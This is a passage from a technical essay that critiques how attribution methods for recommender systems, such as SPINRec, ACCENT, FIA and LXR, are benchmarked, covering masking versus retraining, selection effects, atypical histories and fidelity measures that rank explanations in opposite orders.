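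| Method | Matrix factorization | Autoencoder | NCF | Autoencoder, 2 hidden | Autoencoder, 4 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 | 0.903 | 0.687 |
| PI | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.922 | 0.770 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.921 | 0.752 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 | 0.952 | 0.840 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 | 0.983 | 0.906 |
| LIRE | 0.588 | 0.345 | 0.301 | 0.967 | 0.909 |
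| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.976 | 0.906 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 | 0.985 | 0.938 |
| SHAP4Rec | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 | 0.994 | 0.978 |

SPINRec did best in every column, and its lead over LXR and FIA on the averaged measures was statistically significant. With matrix factorization, the difference between SPINRec and PI was small.

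The last two columns are closer to what a user would see. The recommended film stayed in the autoencoder's top five 90% of the time when the two films that SPINRec ranked highest were hidden, and 99% of the time when ACCENT's two were hidden. So for most users, no method found two films whose removal made the recommendation disappear. Barkan and colleagues left one-film explanations out of the paper's main results because the scores were unstable and hardly separated the methods, although a "because you watched" message usually names one film.

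The cause may be the length of the histories rather than poor attributions. In the version of MovieLens 1M that Nguyen and colleagues use, the average history has 95 films, and two of them may not matter enough to displace the recommendation. Yahoo Music histories average about 27 items, and the recommendation stayed in the autoencoder's top five 74% of the time after the test hid SPINRec's top two items. A history of 95 films contains only 4,465 pairs, so researchers could try every pair for a sample of users and find the lowest POS that any method could reach. Without that minimum, it is hard to say whether 0.903 is poor or nearly the best possible.

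### Choosing a map with the test measure

Some of SPINRec's lead may come from using a fidelity measure to choose among several maps. Barkan and colleagues call this measure s but don't say which one they used. Their plot of fidelity against the number of sampled histories shows INS, so INS is a reasonable guess.

The results don't establish which measure s is. With two films on the autoencoder, SPINRec raised INS from PI's 1.987 to 3.626, while DEL improved only from 0.814 to 0.808, as expected if s were INS. With matrix factorization, INS and DEL hardly changed, but CDCG improved from 0.884 to 0.859, which suggests that s is based on rank. Choosing a new map for each measure would produce both patterns and give SPINRec a much larger advantage than using one measure throughout.

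Picking the best of several maps can have a large effect by itself. Suppose ten maps each left the recommended film in the top five 92.2% of the time, like PI's, and succeeded or failed independently. Choosing the best map for each user by POS would lower that figure to 0.922¹⁰, or 44%. SPINRec's figure is much higher, at 90.3%, probably because its maps mostly identify the same films. But even slight variation between maps could improve the figure by two percentage points.

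Using masking to choose an explanation is reasonable in practice, since a developer can check an explanation before showing it, but it makes the comparison unfair to methods limited to one attempt. A fairer benchmark would use one measure to choose SPINRec's map and a less closely related measure to test it, or allow ten candidates for every method. It should also include a direct search that masks each film in turn, because a developer with enough compute for SPINRec's masking usually has enough for that search too.

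### Why ACCENT falls behind FIA

How ACCENT and FIA compare depends on whether the test uses retraining or masking. After retraining, ACCENT's explanations held about as often as FIA's and were much shorter. Under masking, FIA had a lower averaged POS@5 than ACCENT for all three recommenders on both MovieLens and Yahoo.

An obvious explanation is that retraining and masking measure different effects. In the worked example, an influence function ranks B above A because removing A and refitting leaves X's score unchanged. But masking A leaves only 33% of the score, while masking B leaves 67%. A correct estimate of the effect of refitting would therefore do poorly on this masking test.

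But this can't be the whole reason, because ACCENT is built on FIA's estimates. If those estimates were unsuitable for masking, FIA should have done badly too, but it scored almost the same as PI. The original FIA adjusts a stored user vector, which these recommenders don't have, so the benchmark must use an adapted version. Barkan and colleagues describe it as estimating the effect of each "user feature", meaning an entry in the history. Their version may measure something close to masking, which would explain FIA's good results.

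A more likely cause is that ACCENT looks for interactions that narrow the gap between the top item and a particular replacement, while the benchmark measures how far the top item falls. In the earlier example with three clicks, the top item led the runner-up by 0.10 and the third item by 0.15. Suppose the top item's score is 1 and masking has the effects given there. Hiding click P lowers the top item's score to 0.70 but leaves it first, because the other items' scores fall almost as far. Hiding click R lowers the top item's score only to 0.95 but puts the third item first. P therefore does better on DEL, while R, the click ACCENT would choose, does better on POS@1.

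If the target is the cause, ACCENT should do better in a masking test that matches that target, such as one that counts how often two recommendations change places. However, the exact target made little difference to success after retraining. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* also reports results for a version of ACCENT that always narrows the gap to whichever item is currently second. This version raised the success rate for RCF by 0.22 percentage points, or one user in 452, and made the explanations longer.

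The implementation may also matter. Barkan and colleagues say that ACCENT extends FIA to capture "second-order model effects", whereas the original ACCENT extends FIA from one item to a pair. ACCENT also returns a set of interactions for one replacement item, while the averaged measures require a ranking of the user's whole history. Each candidate replacement gives a different ranking, so the result depends on how the benchmark combines the rankings.

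Nguyen and colleagues ran their own masking tests and also found that ACCENT did worse than LXR and LIME-RS for matrix factorization on both MovieLens and Yahoo. This supports the benchmark's ordering, but they reused public implementations where possible, so the two studies may share some code. On MovieLens, their version of ACCENT returned exactly one film in almost every case, whereas the original needed an average of 4.7 interactions for NCF. ACCENT should keep adding films until it predicts that the order will change, and it would be surprising if one film from a history of 95 were nearly always enough. Either the influence estimates were much too large or the stopping rule was different.

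An experiment could separate these causes by giving both methods the same influence estimates on the same recommender. It would then test each method's choices by masking and by retraining, each time measuring the fall in the top item's score and the change in order. RCF would suit this experiment because it uses the history both as an input and in training.

### Histories unlike any user's

Masking items can create a history unlike any in the training data, so the recommender's score may fall because the input is unusual, not because the masked items mattered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists such inputs among the known problems with evaluating explanations by removing features.

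Hiding two films from a history of 95 is unlikely to cause much trouble, since many real users have histories of 93. The risk is greater for INS, which keeps only the named films, and for the later steps of the averaged measures, which leave almost no films in the history. MovieLens 1M includes only people who rated at least 20 films, so a history of two is far from typical.

The autoencoder's INS scores show that this is a practical problem. INS is supposed to measure how much of the original score the named films recover, but SPINRec's 3.626 means that the recommended film had about 3.6 times its original probability when the model saw only two films. A short, uniform history probably lets the autoencoder concentrate its probability on a few items, so a high INS may partly reflect how narrow the shortened history is.

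Comparing the results with those from removing random sets of the same number of items from the same histories would show how much of the change comes from shortening the history. Training the recommender with some items hidden at random would make the altered histories more like its training data, but it would also produce a different recommender to explain.

ROAR removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and retrains the model on what is left, so the model learns to predict without them. Shanklin and colleagues exclude it from their framework because it changes the model itself. For a recommender, ROAR would test a refitted model instead of masking inputs to the original one, so the two tests might disagree even for a perfect attribution.

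Researchers can also test the measure itself. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which covers images, time series and text, deliberately degrades good explainers and checks whether a measure ranks the originals and degraded versions in the known order. A similar check for recommenders could rank films by the exact effect of masking each one, randomly swap a growing share of the ranking, and see whether POS or INS gets steadily worse.

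### Measures that reverse each other

Two measures may rank explanations differently even when neither has a technical fault. Shanklin and colleagues call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pair among three common measures. Two of these, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, correspond closely to DEL and INS, but subtract scores instead of dividing them.

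A recommender with redundant films shows how the reversal happens. Suppose the score is

0.6 × min(1, a + b) + 0.4c,

where a, b and c are 1 for films in the history and 0 for hidden ones. The user has watched all three, so the score is 1.

| Film named | DEL | INS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 |

DEL favours C because B makes up for A when A is hidden, but nothing makes up for C. INS favours A because A alone supports more of the score.

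The same reversal occurs in the SPINRec benchmark. When each method selected two films for the MovieLens autoencoder, cosine similarity had an INS of 2.81 and LXR had 2.82, both above FIA's 2.00. But hiding FIA's films left 81% of the score, while hiding the other methods' films left 90% and 91%. Films similar to the recommended one may support it strongly by themselves and still be easy to replace with the rest of the history.

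ACCENT's ranking also depends on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with matrix factorization on MovieLens, and its averaged POS@5 was 0.209, worse than LXR's 0.153. They also hid films in the opposite order, starting with the least important, which should leave the recommendation in place for as long as possible. Higher scores are better on this second test, and ACCENT scored 0.572 against LXR's 0.533. LXR seems better at finding the most important films and ACCENT at finding unimportant ones.

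The third measure, infidelity, checks whether attributions predict changes in the score. It is the average of

(predicted change − actual change)²

over a chosen set of alterations to the input. In the three-film example, masking one film at a time gives attributions of 0, 0 and 0.4, while integrated gradients gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the test hides one film at random, the first set has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.06. If it hides A and B together, the first has an infidelity of 0.36 and the second 0. The attributions and the formula are the same in both tests, and only the alterations differ.

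Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are mostly not measurement errors. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of films leaves unclear whether the recommendation needs those films or whether they would be enough to produce it. Their framework describes eight existing measures in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to use, what counts as a good response and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, where the law settles some of the choices and leaves others open.

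A user who wants to get rid of a recommendation needs to know which films it depends on, so POS and DEL are suitable. A developer who wants to know whether two films alone would produce the same recommendation needs INS. Averaging all the measures into one fidelity score would hide this difference.

### What a sound test must specify

Researchers testing an attribution should first state whether they hide interactions from a fixed model or delete them and retrain. They should also name the outcome they measure, such as a fall in an item's score, an item leaving the top five, or two items changing places. Results for one outcome can't replace results for another. Varasteh and colleagues had to define their own measures for pairs of items because none were established.

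Researchers should hide the same number of items for every method and state how they hide them. If a method uses masking to choose its explanation, they should name the measure it optimises and judge the result with a different one. Hiding random items provides a useful baseline, and an exhaustive search over small sets shows the best possible result for sets of that size.

The results should also include the recommender's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that explanations held less often for models that fitted their training data better. *CFX-Metric*, code from a research group at the University of Innsbruck, accompanies a paper on whether researchers are explaining flawed recommenders without reporting how well those recommenders perform. A method could look good because its recommender barely prefers its top item, so hiding almost anything displaces that item.

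A complete test specification can be short. For example, a test could use a fixed autoencoder of known accuracy, hide the three films each attribution method selects by setting their input entries to zero, and report how often the top item leaves the top ten. It would compare this rate with the rates for hiding three random films and the three most effective films. Repeating the test on several separately trained copies of the autoencoder would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the training run.
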